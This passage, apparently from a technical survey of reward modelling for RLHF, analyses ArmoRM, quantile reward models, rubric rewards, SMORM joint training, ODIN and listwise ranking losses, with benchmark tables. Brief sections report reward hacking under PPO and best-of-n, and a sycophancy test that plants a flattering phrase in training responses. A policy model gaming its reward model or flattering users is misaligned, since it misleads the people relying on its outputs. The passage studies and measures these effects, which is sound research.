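The sum is the chosen response's average lead under the current weights. Training therefore moves weight towards attributes on which the chosen response leads by more than this average. In the example with A at (4, 1) and B at (2, 4), suppose that labellers chose B and that the weights are equal. B's lead is −2 on helpfulness and 3 on safety, averaging 0.5, so training lowers the weight on helpfulness and raises it on safety.

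Under this rule, an attribute gains weight on a type of prompt if its score helps predict the labels there, regardless of its name or whether a person would consider it relevant. If two attributes always have the same δ, the gate's starting values determine how they share the weight.

### Results on RewardBench in 2024

ArmoRM ranked first on RewardBench when Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) announced it in May 2024. It scored 89.0% overall, against 83.6% for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone. Both figures include a fifth category, made up of older test sets, at half weight. Later comparisons usually drop this category. The table shows the other four categories and their unweighted average, in percent. The pair model is a separate Llama 3 8B model that takes both responses as input together, and the last row is a variant of ArmoRM by Nicolai Dorka.

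| Model | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model (the backbone's source) | 84.7 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Pair model | 87.1 | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 |
| ArmoRM | 90.8 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
| Quantile version of ArmoRM | 91.2 | 97.2 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 98.0 |

ArmoRM scored 11.7 points higher than the Bradley-Terry model on Chat Hard and 10.9 points higher on Reasoning, but 2.5 points lower on Chat. The Chat Hard and Reasoning gains are far larger than sampling error could explain. ArmoRM's overall score was within 0.3 points of that of NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model, though NVIDIA's model scored 10 points higher on Chat Hard.

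ArmoRM and the Bradley-Terry model score the same hidden states, so comparing them isolates the effect of how features are read out of a hidden state. Whatever ArmoRM used to judge the Chat Hard pairs was already in h after ordinary pairwise training, but the Bradley-Terry head made less use of it. The experiment can't show that regression on attributes would make a backbone form better features, because the backbone never changed.

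Later in 2024, Skywork's reward model scored 92.5% with the plain pairwise loss and curated pairs, on the similar Llama 3.1 8B backbone. So the result also doesn't show that a model of this size needs more than the plain loss to do as well.

### Separating the gate from the attributes

ArmoRM differs from the Bradley-Terry model in its attribute ratings, its verbosity correction, its gate, and the pairs that trained the gate. Wang and colleagues changed all four together and published no ablation that separates their effects.

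Three cheap experiments on the saved hidden states would help:

- **Fixed weights.** Learn one set of 19 positive weights from the same pairs and use it for every prompt. The difference from ArmoRM would be the contribution of the gate.
- **One free vector.** Train an ordinary scalar head with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same frozen states and the same pairs. If it matched ArmoRM, neither the attributes nor the gate would be necessary for the accuracy.
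- **No verbosity correction.** Retrain the gate on the raw attribute scores. Any change would show how much the correction contributes, and comparing long and short chosen responses would show where.

The new labels could explain much of the gain. The gate's preference data include 80,000 pairs from a project on checking mathematical solutions step by step, which may have helped with Reasoning. The pair model reached 94.7% on Reasoning without any attribute scores, so most of the gain there doesn't require them. Chat Hard is better evidence for the method, since the pair model scored only 65.8%. But GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, the largest of the rated datasets, and parts of Chat Hard, so ArmoRM may have learned to agree with GPT-4 more closely. The backbone had probably already been trained on some of the preference labels, because Wang and colleagues took several of the preference datasets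 in the form that Dong and colleagues had prepared.

The closest published experiment to an ablation is in Dorka's *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024). It kept ArmoRM's backbone, 19 attributes, verbosity penalties and method for training the gate, but changed the regression. For each attribute, Dorka fitted 19 quantiles of the rating, from the 5th percentile to the 95th, which takes 361 linear regressions instead of 19. The loss for quantile τ is τ times the error when the rating is above the prediction and 1 − τ times the error when it is below, so the loss is lowest when a share τ of the ratings fall below the prediction.

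To rank responses, Dorka uses the expected value of the combined distribution, which is roughly the average of its 19 quantiles. Each quantile is a linear function of h, so their average is too. If V_i is the average of the 19 vectors for attribute i, then the score before the verbosity correction is again

(Σ g_i(x) V_i)·h.

For ranking, the quantile model is thus another ArmoRM with differently fitted attribute vectors. It scored 0.4 points higher than ArmoRM on average and 1.7 points higher on Chat Hard, both less than one standard error. Dorka suspects that it copes better with conflicting annotations, but the improvement may not be real. The two models also differ in other settings, since he penalised large regression weights, used at most 60,000 ratings per attribute and trained the gate for fewer steps. The experiment is more useful as a replication, because someone else fitted the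 attribute vectors and the gate afresh, with less data, and got almost the same accuracy. Dorka mentions that fixed weights would also work with his method but doesn't test them.

The gate combines the distributions by averaging matching quantiles, which hides disagreement between attributes. If one attribute's score is certain to be 0.2 and another's is certain to be 0.8, equal weights put all the mass of the combined distribution at 0.5. A mixture would have half its mass at each value.

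### What a gate weight explains

Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM mainly for interpretability. If a reward model's output could be divided into, for example, 40% for helpfulness and 60% for length, a developer could see the length bias and remove it. ArmoRM's score divides exactly into 19 products of a coefficient and an attribute score, but the experiments measure only accuracy on RewardBench, so they don't show whether people can use this division to understand the model.

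Wang and colleagues' model card for ArmoRM includes a discouraging example, in which code complexity gets the largest coefficient for a prompt that has nothing to do with code. The prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and the three largest coefficients by absolute value, after the verbosity correction, are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction following.

Such results are unsurprising given how ArmoRM learns. The regression for code complexity used only responses to coding tasks, so its output on a list of synonyms is an extrapolation and could reflect almost any property of the text. If that property happened to predict the labels on similar prompts, the gate would have given the output weight. The output's name describes the ratings used to train it, which are weak evidence of what it measures on a different kind of prompt.

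Overlap between attributes also makes the weights harder to interpret. The 19 outputs include two for helpfulness, two for instruction following and several for overall quality. A low weight on HelpSteer's helpfulness doesn't mean that helpfulness has little effect on the score, since UltraFeedback's version may have a high weight instead. The weights in this example are also widely spread. Each of the 16 coefficients that the card doesn't list is below 0.079 in absolute value, so a short list of the largest ones leaves out much of the score.

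A large coefficient may not affect the ranking either, because an attribute on which two responses score the same adds nothing to the difference between their rewards. The same is true of the sparse-autoencoder features. Explaining why ArmoRM preferred one response requires multiplying each of the 19 coefficients by the difference between the two responses' scores on that attribute. This explains the last step of the calculation exactly, but it doesn't show which words in the response changed an attribute score.

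### Looking further back with reward-lens

Nadaf (2026) used *reward-lens*, a software library for analysing the internal calculations of reward models, to compare ArmoRM with a Skywork model trained on pairs. Most of the library's methods need a single scoring direction, but ArmoRM has a different one for each prompt, so Nadaf used the plain average of the 19 attribute vectors. This average replaces the gate's weights with a fixed 1/19 for every attribute and leaves out the verbosity correction, so the results from these methods don't measure the gate's effect.

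Nadaf projects the hidden state after each layer onto the reward model's scoring direction and records when the gap between two responses first reaches half its final size. Skywork's model reached this point about 90% of the way through its layers for all four kinds of response pair. ArmoRM reached it earlier, between 64% and 78% of the way through, and varied much more between pairs. Nadaf interprets the difference as a sign of ArmoRM's design, which combines many attribute scores through a gate.

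This interpretation is doubtful because ArmoRM's layers come from a model trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Wang and colleagues added the attributes and the gate after that training, so neither can have changed how the layers work. The backbones, their training data or the averaged direction could explain the difference. The final gaps along that direction were small, averaging only 0.02 for pairs that test correctness, and half of a very small gap is easy to reach early by chance. Correctness pairs also had the earliest and most variable results. Running the same analysis on the original Bradley-Terry model, with its own head, would separate the effect of the backbone from that of the chosen direction.

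Nadaf's main finding is that two ways of attributing a reward model's score to its components give different results. The final hidden state is the sum of every layer's contributions, so projecting each contribution onto the scoring direction splits the score exactly into parts. Nadaf compared the size of each part with the effect of patching, which replaces a component's activity on the chosen response with its activity on the rejected one and measures how far the score falls. The two measures were essentially unrelated in ArmoRM, with an average rank correlation of −0.03, and weakly negatively correlated in Skywork's model, at −0.26. Late layers contributed most to the sum, but in Skywork's model replacing early ones often lowered the score far more. The exact correlations mean little because patching used one pair for each of three kinds of comparison, but the results are still a reason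 not to treat a component's share of a score as its causal effect.

The library also tests for biases by scoring pairs that differ in one property. ArmoRM gave higher scores to confident wording and heavy formatting, lower scores to sycophancy, and almost the same scores regardless of length. The verbosity correction was meant to produce this length result, but the tests used three pairs for length and two for each of the other properties, while Nadaf recommends at least 30.

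One could study the gate by computing w(x) for many prompts and measuring how much its direction varies. If the direction hardly changed, fixed weights would do nearly as well. If it changed a lot, one could test which edits to a response change the score under one prompt but not under another.

### Rubrics with constrained signs

Another way to make the parts of a score meaningful is to have a language model grade each one. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 rubric items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. Their experiments used 89 of these, mostly ones that varied between responses. A judge model scores the response on each item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores.

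The weights are the same for every prompt, so there is no gate. Instead, the judge accounts for context when grading. For example, a factual answer shouldn't lose points for lacking critical feedback when nobody asked for any. A weight is therefore easier to interpret than ArmoRM's coefficient on code complexity, provided the judge applies the item correctly. This method also needs much more compute than ArmoRM, which gets all its attribute scores from a single pass through the backbone.

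Gaebler and colleagues estimated the weights by having a language model rank responses according to the constitution, then fitting the weighted sum to those rankings. They did this separately with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, with each model serving as its own judge. Although the constitution discourages sycophancy, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma. It was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

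The positive weight may mean that Gemma's rankings favoured sycophantic responses, as Gaebler and colleagues conclude. But when many items in a regression are correlated, each item's weight also depends on the other items. If Gemma preferred warm responses and its warmth scores were noisy, the sycophancy score could get a positive weight by standing in for warmth.

They then tested whether changing the weight changes behaviour. They fine-tuned each model on the highest-reward candidate response to each prompt, then had it rate the same text after the user said they liked it and after the user said they disliked it. A stronger penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings for all three models, even for arguments, although the training texts were only poems and mathematical solutions. Some difference remained, partly because the judge sometimes gave the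 more sycophantic response the lower sycophancy score. This is better evidence that the item measures what its name suggests than any available for ArmoRM's attributes.

Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version with sign constraints, in which desirable behaviours can't have negative weights and undesirable ones can't have positive weights. Two items on political argument were exempt. The results were similar. With these constraints, a response that is at least as good on every constrained item, and equal on the two exempt ones, can never get a lower reward. ArmoRM's softmax gives a comparable guarantee, but it forces every weight to be positive, including the one on verbosity, so verbosity needs a separate correction. A sign constraint would let the labels determine the size of the verbosity penalty.

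Even when one item's weight is constrained, the same preference can still enter the reward through correlated items. If the rankings favour flattery and the sycophancy weight can't go above zero, a positive weight on encouragement might reward some of the same responses.

An experiment on gender bias suggests that the choice of rubric items can matter more than constraints on the signs of their weights. Gaebler and colleagues altered a growing share of preference labels to favour stereotypical job recommendations. As the share grew, models fine-tuned with ordinary neural reward models gave more stereotypical advice, while those fine-tuned with rubric rewards changed little, with or without sign constraints. One rubric item records whether comparable people are treated differently, but not which group benefits. No weight on that item can therefore favour the stereotype, though weights on other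 items could if those items were correlated with it.

ArmoRM is also limited to a fixed set of attributes, but less strictly, because its attribute vectors can use any feature of the hidden state that helps predict the ratings. If raters gave stereotypical recommendations higher marks for helpfulness, the helpfulness vector could learn to track the stereotype, and a positive gate weight would carry it into the score.

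## Training pairwise and attribute heads together

ArmoRM added its attribute outputs to a finished backbone, and NVIDIA's best two-stage model learned from ratings first and pairs afterwards. A model can also train on both kinds of label at once, so that each kind can change the hidden states used to predict the other. Zhang, Liu and colleagues do this with SMORM (Joint Single and Multi-Objective Reward Model), described in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025, published at ICLR 2026).

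### One backbone, two heads

SMORM has one backbone and two linear heads. The pairwise head outputs r_s = w·h, and the attribute head outputs r_k = w_k·h for each rated attribute k. Training minimises the sum of two losses,

L = −log σ(w·h_c − w·h_r) + Σ (w_k·h − y_k)²,

where the first term is an average over preference pairs and the second an average over rated responses. The two terms have equal weight by default, and the pairs and ratings can come from different datasets.

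The trained model offers three scores, all from a single pass through the backbone:

- **SMORM-F** is the output of the pairwise head.
- **SMORM-L** is the plain average of the attribute outputs.
- **SMORM-M** averages the scores of both heads.

The plain average in SMORM-L is questionable because the formula, as written, gives verbosity the same positive weight as correctness, whereas NVIDIA gave verbosity a negative weight. SMORM-M has a scale problem because pairwise scores need not fall in the same range as the ratings. If two responses differ by 3 on the pairwise head and by 0.3 on the attribute average, their order depends almost entirely on the pairwise head. This may be why SMORM-F and SMORM-M perform similarly in the experiments.

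### ODIN's separate head for length

An earlier model with two heads tries to keep one feature out of the score. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, train a quality head r_Q and a length head r_L with a single pairwise loss on their sum. They add the penalty

|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length),

where ρ is the correlation within a training batch, so the length head absorbs length and the quality head avoids it. Another penalty, |w_Q·w_L|, pushes the two scoring vectors towards being perpendicular. After training, the researchers discard the length head.

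ODIN needs no ratings because it can measure length by counting tokens. SMORM does need them, and it doesn't restrict which features its pairwise head uses, so that head could still depend on length as much as a plain reward model does.

Chen and colleagues trained ODIN from a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model on about 22,000 comparisons. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on test pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Their results look less complete when split by which response is longer:

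| Reward model | Accuracy, chosen response longer | Accuracy, rejected response longer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 86.8 | 39.3 |
| ODIN, quality head | 82.4 | 45.4 |

The chosen response is longer in 66% of the test pairs. Based on these figures, the quality head still scores the longer response higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the plain model. Like ArmoRM's verbosity correction, the penalty pools responses to different prompts, so it can miss a preference for length among responses to the same prompt.

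### How ratings could change the pairwise score

As with NVIDIA's separate attribute outputs, SMORM's heads can affect each other only through the backbone.

The pairwise loss pushes the chosen response's hidden state along w and the rejected one's in the opposite direction. The regression loss pushes a response's hidden state along each w_k, by an amount proportional to the error on that attribute. If a step of size η could move h directly, the pairwise score would change by

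−2η Σ (r_k − y_k)(w·w_k).

So if the model underestimates a response's correctness and w·w_k is positive for correctness, the regression step also raises the response's pairwise score. In real training, h changes only through updates to the backbone's parameters, which affect other responses too.

Training on ratings can also help a model learn a feature that the pairwise loss does little to teach. If length alone already gives most pairs a large gap, σ(−Δ) is small and the pairwise loss does little to make the model represent correctness more clearly. The regression loss still trains the model to represent correctness, because length doesn't predict HelpSteer2's correctness ratings well.

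In the made-up dataset from the second section, length moves the hidden state by 10 and correctness by 1, and length counts 25 times as much after the first step. If regression had already raised the shift for correctness to 5, the two features would count equally. But regression on verbosity might also strengthen length, and if it doubled the shift for length to 20, length would count four times as much as correctness. The joint loss can therefore make useful features easier for the pairwise head to learn, but the head may still not rely on them.

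### Theorem 1: a bound between the two scores

Zhang and colleagues' first theorem concerns the average attribute output, r_m. For every prompt and response,

r_m ≥ c·r_s − ε,

where c and ε are constants. The theorem assumes that hidden states have bounded size, that both heads have reached the minimum of their losses over the whole population, and that the matrices Σ_S and Σ_M are positive definite. Σ_S is the average of (h_c − h_r)(h_c − h_r)ᵀ over pairs, and Σ_M is the average of hhᵀ over rated responses.

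The remaining assumption is a non-negative aggregate correlation between the heads. Write μ for the average of h_c − h_r and C for the average of hyᵀ, where y is the vector of ratings. The components of

α = μᵀ Σ_M⁻¹ C

must have a sum of at least zero. This is weaker than it looks. Σ_M⁻¹C is the least-squares solution for the attribute head, so α_k is the chosen response's average lead on predicted attribute k. The assumption requires only that these leads don't add up to a negative number. Rejected responses could score higher on verbosity as long as chosen ones made up for it elsewhere.

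The constant c has a similar meaning because, in the proof, it is the chosen response's average lead on r_m divided by its average lead on r_s. If those leads are 0.3 and 0.6, c is 0.5.

The strength of the bound depends on ε, which allows for everything in the attribute scores that doesn't vary with the pairwise score. ε grows with the size of the hidden states, and it becomes very large if the differences between hidden states barely vary in some direction, which is likely with thousands of coordinates. Suppose the average attribute score ranges from −2 to 2 after centring, c is 0.5 and a response has a pairwise score of 2. If ε is 0.2, the response's attribute score must be at least 0.8, but if ε is 5, it need only be at least −4, which is true of every response. Zhang and colleagues give no estimate of ε for a trained model.

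They also argue that a higher pairwise score r_s implies a higher lower bound on the attribute score r_m. This is true, but the response with the higher pairwise score can still have the lower attribute score. With c = 0.5 and ε = 1, responses with pairwise scores of 2 and 1 have lower bounds of 0 and −0.5, but their attribute scores could be 0.1 and 1.5. The proof also limits how far r_m can exceed c·r_s, so the two scores must rank a pair of responses the same way if their pairwise scores differ by more than 2ε/c, which is 4 in this example.

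Another weakness is that the proof replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a squared error on the grounds that both favour the same scoring direction, which they generally don't. In the made-up dataset, correctness counts about five times as much as length at the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss and about eleven times as much at the minimum of the squared error.

More importantly, the theorem takes the hidden states as given, so it would apply equally to two heads trained separately on a frozen backbone, where neither can influence the other. It therefore can't show that learning from ratings improves the pairwise score.

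### Theorem 2: more information, less error

The second theorem, which does concern the backbone, states that in the limit of large samples, joint training gives each head a lower mean squared error than training it alone. A companion lemma connects errors in reward to errors in predicted preference. Because the slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, an error of 0.4 in a reward gap changes the predicted preference by at most 0.1.

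The proof relies on Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine a model's parameters. Adding a task can increase this information but never reduce it. For a maximum-likelihood estimate from a very large sample, the random error in both the parameters and the scores shrinks as the information grows.

This argument assumes that a single setting of the backbone is exactly right for both tasks, that the ratings have Gaussian noise, and that the estimates have no systematic error. A model with 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 40,000 pairs, is far from the large-sample limit. The same reasoning would support adding more pairs, so it isn't specific to attributes.

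Weighting one loss too heavily can make the other head worse. When Zhang and colleagues gave the regression loss ten times the weight of the pairwise loss, the pairwise head did slightly worse than a plain reward model. With a relative weight of 0.01, the attribute head did slightly worse than one trained on ratings alone. At weights in between, both heads did better than these baselines.

### Benchmark results

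The larger setting combines 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback with UltraFeedback's GPT-generated ratings of about 240,000 responses. The smaller one combines 40,000 pairs with HelpSteer2's 20,000 human-rated responses. The table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent, with the pairwise head labeled SMORM-F and the attribute head labeled SMORM-L.

| Backbone and setting | Pairwise head alone | Pairwise head, joint | Attribute head alone | Attribute head, joint |
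|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, larger | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, smaller | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, larger | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, smaller | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

On RM-Bench, the Mistral model's attribute head rose from 52.0% to 64.4% in the smaller setting. The attribute head gained between 2 and 6 points in the other three cases. These differences are well above sampling error, but they vary by category. More than half of the Gemma pairwise head's improvement in the smaller setting came from Safety, where it rose from 66.2% to 81.1%.

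However, the baselines are weak. Ahrabian and colleagues used regression alone on HelpSteer2 and averaged 80.4% on backbones above 6 billion parameters, about the same as the jointly trained Mistral attribute head. They fitted the weights for combining attributes, while Zhang and colleagues took a plain average. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the average with an ArmoRM-style gate trained on the 40,000 pairs, the Mistral model's score rose from 79.9% to 89.0%. Much of the attribute head's apparent weakness may therefore come from how its outputs are combined.

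The pairwise baselines can also be weak. In a preliminary experiment with Llama 3.2 3B and Skywork's 80,000 pairs, the plain model scored 65.8% and SMORM-F scored 69.6%. Both scores are far below the 80.3% that Xie and colleagues reached with the plain loss in a similar set-up.

Zhang and colleagues' gated 7B model scores 89.0% and NVIDIA's 70B attribute model scores 88.8%, a tie given the sampling error, although Zhang and colleagues emphasise that their model wins. Their comparison also lists NVIDIA's 340B model at 93.7% overall, apparently because its figures are shifted by one column. Their appendix gives the correct figure, 92.0%.

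### Extra labels as a rival explanation

SMORM's pairwise head benefits from a backbone also trained on thousands of ratings, while the plain model is trained only on pairs. The gain could come from the extra information in the ratings rather than from anything specific to regression. At 70 billion parameters, NVIDIA's gain from regression followed by pairwise training disappeared when the pairs contained no new judgements.

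Zhang and colleagues ran a partial control for the attribute head. They built preference pairs from the attribute ratings, so the joint model had no new labels. With Llama 3.2 3B, the attribute head's RewardBench accuracy rose from 51.3% to 56.8% on HelpSteer2 and from 50.0% to 56.3% on UltraFeedback. The pairwise loss seems to help even without new information, but both baselines were at chance level, so it may only have fixed training runs that had failed.

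A good control for the pairwise head would be to shuffle the ratings between responses, which keeps the second loss but removes the information the ratings carry about each response. Another would be to train the plain model on extra pairs derived from HelpSteer2.

In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) train a reward model, GRM, without any ratings. They keep the backbone's original output layer and train it to generate text while the reward head learns from pairs, which is meant to stop the randomly initialised head from distorting useful features. In the smaller setting, the best version of GRM scored 69.5% with Gemma, against SMORM-F's 71.0%. With Mistral, Yang and colleagues report 77.8% to 78.6% for four versions, which equals or exceeds SMORM-F's 77.8%, but Zhang and colleagues list the same four at 74.9%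 to 76.4%.

On Mistral, a second task that preserves the backbone's features helped about as much as one that adds human ratings. Neither paper tests a backbone above 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may benefit less from either method.

### What the attribute outputs track

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues examine why attribute-only models do poorly on RM-Bench. They divide the score gap between two responses into a part for quality (helpfulness, correctness and coherence) and a part for style (complexity and verbosity). They attribute the poor results to errors in the style outputs, which can outweigh a small difference in quality even when both responses have the same style.

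Their measurements suggest a more basic problem. The table shows the average normalised difference between the correct and incorrect responses' scores on each output, with positive values where the correct response scores higher. The correct response is the more elaborate one in Easy comparisons and the plainer one in Hard comparisons.

| Output and training | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
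| Correctness, ratings only | −0.32 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Correctness, joint | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Helpfulness, ratings only | −0.11 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Helpfulness, joint | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Complexity, ratings only | 0.90 | 0.17 | −0.56 |
| Complexity, joint | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.30 |
| Verbosity, ratings only | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Verbosity, joint | −0.30 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

When trained on ratings only, the output named "correctness" doesn't distinguish right from wrong on average and instead scores the plainer response higher. After joint training, it scores correct responses above incorrect ones by almost the same margin whatever the style, as expected of an output that tracks correctness. This is the most direct evidence in the paper that joint training changes features and not just accuracy.

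The joint verbosity output gives elaborate responses lower scores, which is puzzling. Zhang and colleagues may have reversed the ratings so that a higher number means less verbose, in which case the plain average would penalise verbosity after all. Otherwise the output measures something other than verbosity.

On RM-Bench, NVIDIA's 340B model, one of the released attribute models in the appendix, scores within a point overall of Skywork's earlier Llama model, which was trained on pairs. The NVIDIA model is less accurate on Easy, where elaborate style favors the correct response (81.0% against 89.0%), and more accurate on Hard, where style favors the wrong one (56.1% against 46.6%).

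All of this concerns how pairs affect the attribute outputs. There is no comparable breakdown of SMORM-F on Easy and Hard for the reverse claim, that ratings improve the features behind the pairwise score.

### Best-of-n and PPO

Zhang and colleagues also used the reward models to select responses and to train a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The gold reward model was a Mistral 7B model trained on all of Unified-Feedback. The in-distribution experiments trained the reward models on 20,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The out-of-distribution experiments trained them on Skywork's 80,000 pairs but still used Unified-Feedback's prompts for the policy. Both sets of experiments used ratings from HelpSteer2.

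In distribution, PPO with the plain reward model raised the gold score slowly and then lowered it, while that model's own score kept rising. GRM started faster but then followed a similar pattern. With SMORM-F and SMORM-M, the gold score rose throughout. In best-of-n sampling with Gemma reward models and up to 405 responses, the gold score fell for the plain model, levelled off for GRM and kept rising for SMORM.

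In the out-of-distribution tests with Gemma, GRM's gold score rose under PPO but fell in best-of-n, while ODIN's fell under PPO but rose in best-of-n. SMORM did best in both. It also beat a combination of separately trained pairwise and attribute models, which together used both kinds of label. This suggests that sharing a backbone helps more than just adding ratings, although the combination had to include the weak attribute score and SMORM-F does not. With Mistral reward models, neither the plain model nor GRM showed clear reward hacking, but SMORM still reached higher gold scores.

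GRM's decline under PPO conflicts with Yang and colleagues' own results, in which its gold score rose with its reward. Both groups used the same policy and gold model, so some of SMORM's advantage may depend on how Zhang and colleagues trained GRM.

The gold model also learned from preference pairs, so it may share the reward models' biases, such as a preference for long answers. GPT-4o also compared the policies on 500 prompts and preferred the SMORM-F policy to the plain one 75.7% of the time in the smaller setting. Its instructions listed level of detail as a criterion, which could also favour longer answers.

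### Direct tests of length and sycophancy

Later work gives reasons for caution about joint heads but doesn't test SMORM's pairwise head for these biases. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on reducing bias in preference learning, including ODIN, and found that none had enough evidence to show it had removed a bias rather than moved it to another feature. True reward fell in at least one setting in five of the works, including a 2025 method by Bu and colleagues that also separates length from quality.

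They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can determine whether a corrected reward model will improve a policy, even if the true quality of every response is known, because the same corrected model can improve one starting policy and make another worse. They recommend optimising at least two different policies and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the results.

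Li and colleagues test sycophancy more directly. They add "Yes, you are right." to a share of the training responses, for example 40%, and then measure accuracy when wrong answers flatter the user. The plain reward model was vulnerable, especially when many training responses contained the phrase, but they compared it only with their own method and one other, neither of which learns from attribute ratings. HelpSteer2 has no rating for sycophancy, so SMORM would depend there on its correctness and helpfulness ratings to counteract the phrase.

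## Learning from rankings of several responses

A labeller who sees several responses to one prompt can rank them all instead of picking the better of two. OpenAI collected such rankings for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) reports that OpenAI then split each ranking of K responses into all K(K − 1)/2 pairs and trained on those. A listwise loss instead uses the whole ranking, or at least more than two responses at a time.

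### Three losses for one ranking

Suppose a labeller ranks A first, B second and C third, and the reward model gives them scores r_A, r_B and r_C. InstructGPT's method adds up the plain Bradley-Terry loss over all three pairs:

L = −log σ(r_A − r_B) − log σ(r_A − r_C) − log σ(r_B − r_C).

The Plackett-Luce model instead describes a labeller who fills the places from the top. She picks the best of the three with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score, then picks the better of the remaining two by the same rule:

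P(A, B, C) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B) + e^(r_C)) × e^(r_B) / (e^(r_B) + e^(r_C)).

The negative log of this probability is the Plackett-Luce loss. Search-engine researchers call it ListMLE, and *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2008 paper by Xia and colleagues. With only two responses, the product reduces to e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), so Bradley-Terry is the two-response case of Plackett-Luce.

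A third option keeps only the first factor. This top-choice loss suits labels that name the best response and leave the others unranked.

The all-pairs loss wrongly treats the three comparisons among responses A, B and C as independent. If all scores are equal, each pairwise outcome has probability ½, so the product for any ranking is 1/8. The six possible rankings therefore have a total probability of 6/8. The loss assigns the remaining 2/8 to the two cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain. With the same scores, Plackett-Luce gives each ranking a probability of 1/6.

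### One update from equal scores

The push on a score is minus the slope of the loss with respect to that score, so a positive push raises it. At the start of training, all three scores are about equal, so each comparison in the all-pairs loss pushes its winner's score by about +½ and its loser's by about −½. A wins twice, B wins once and loses once, and C loses twice.

When three responses ranked A, B, C have equal scores, the first choice in the Plackett-Luce loss pushes A's score up by 2/3 and the other two down by 1/3 each. The second choice adds a push of +1/2 to B and −1/2 to C.

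| Response | All pairs | Plackett-Luce | Top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +2/3 | +2/3 |
| B | 0 | +1/6 | −1/3 |
| C | −1 | −5/6 | −1/3 |

The top-choice loss treats B and C identically, so this ranking teaches the model nothing about why B is better than C. The differences become clearer with five responses:

| Place | All pairs | Plackett-Luce | Top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +0.80 | +0.80 |
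| 2 | +1 | +0.55 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0 | +0.22 | −0.20 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.28 | −0.20 |
| 5 | −2 | −1.28 | −0.20 |

When five responses are ranked, all-pairs training separates the scores of adjacent responses equally fast throughout the ranking. Plackett-Luce treats the ranking as a series of choices from the top down. It separates the bottom two four times as fast as the top two, because the last choice is between only two responses while the first is among all five.

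With a linear head on a frozen backbone, training updates w by multiplying each response's hidden state by its push and adding the results. Suppose that only the best of the five responses is fully correct, only the worst is incoherent, and the two features move the hidden state by the same amount in perpendicular directions. After one step of all-pairs training, correctness and incoherence count equally. With Plackett-Luce, incoherence counts 1.6 times as much as correctness. With the top-choice loss, correctness counts four times as much as incoherence.

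These are effects of early training. If labellers really follow the Plackett-Luce model and the reward model has enough data and capacity, all three losses lead to the same gaps. Even the top-choice loss then trains the model to separate B from C, because some labellers will choose B as the best and fewer will choose C. If 60% choose A, 30% choose B and 10% choose C, the loss is lowest when the gap between B and C is log 3, or about 1.1. With one judgement per prompt, the model has to learn this gap from similar prompts.

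### Graded targets

ListNet, which Wang, Ermon and colleagues credit to Cao and colleagues (2007), uses a numerical target for each response instead of a ranking. Its usual version turns the target values s_i into shares with a softmax, does the same to the model's scores, and compares the two:

L = −Σ q_i log p_i, with q_i = e^(s_i) / Σ e^(s_j) and p_i = e^(r_i) / Σ e^(r_j).

The push on each score is q_i − p_i, the response's target share minus its current share. If A, B and C have ratings of 3, 2 and 0, their target shares are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. When their scores start equal, each has a current share of one third, so the pushes are +0.37, −0.07 and −0.30. B's score falls at first, even though B is the second-best response, because its target share is below one third.

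The loss is lowest when the gaps between the scores equal the gaps between the ratings, here 1 and 2. ListNet therefore resembles regression without the level term, but it weights errors differently. Scoring A one point too low raises the loss about five times as much as scoring C one point too high, because A has most of the target share. A model that can't fit everything will lose accuracy among the poor responses first.

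If the labels are only a ranking, the developer has to invent the target values. Spacing them evenly assumes that first and second place differ as much as fourth and fifth, which the labeller never said.

### What a ranking leaves free

Ranking nine responses instead of two gives information about more of the gaps between scores, but it doesn't fix the scores to an absolute scale. Adding a constant c to the score of every response to a prompt multiplies every exponential in the Plackett-Luce formula by e^c, which cancels from each fraction. The constant also cancels in the other losses above, so the zero point of each prompt's scores remains arbitrary, as with plain Bradley-Terry.

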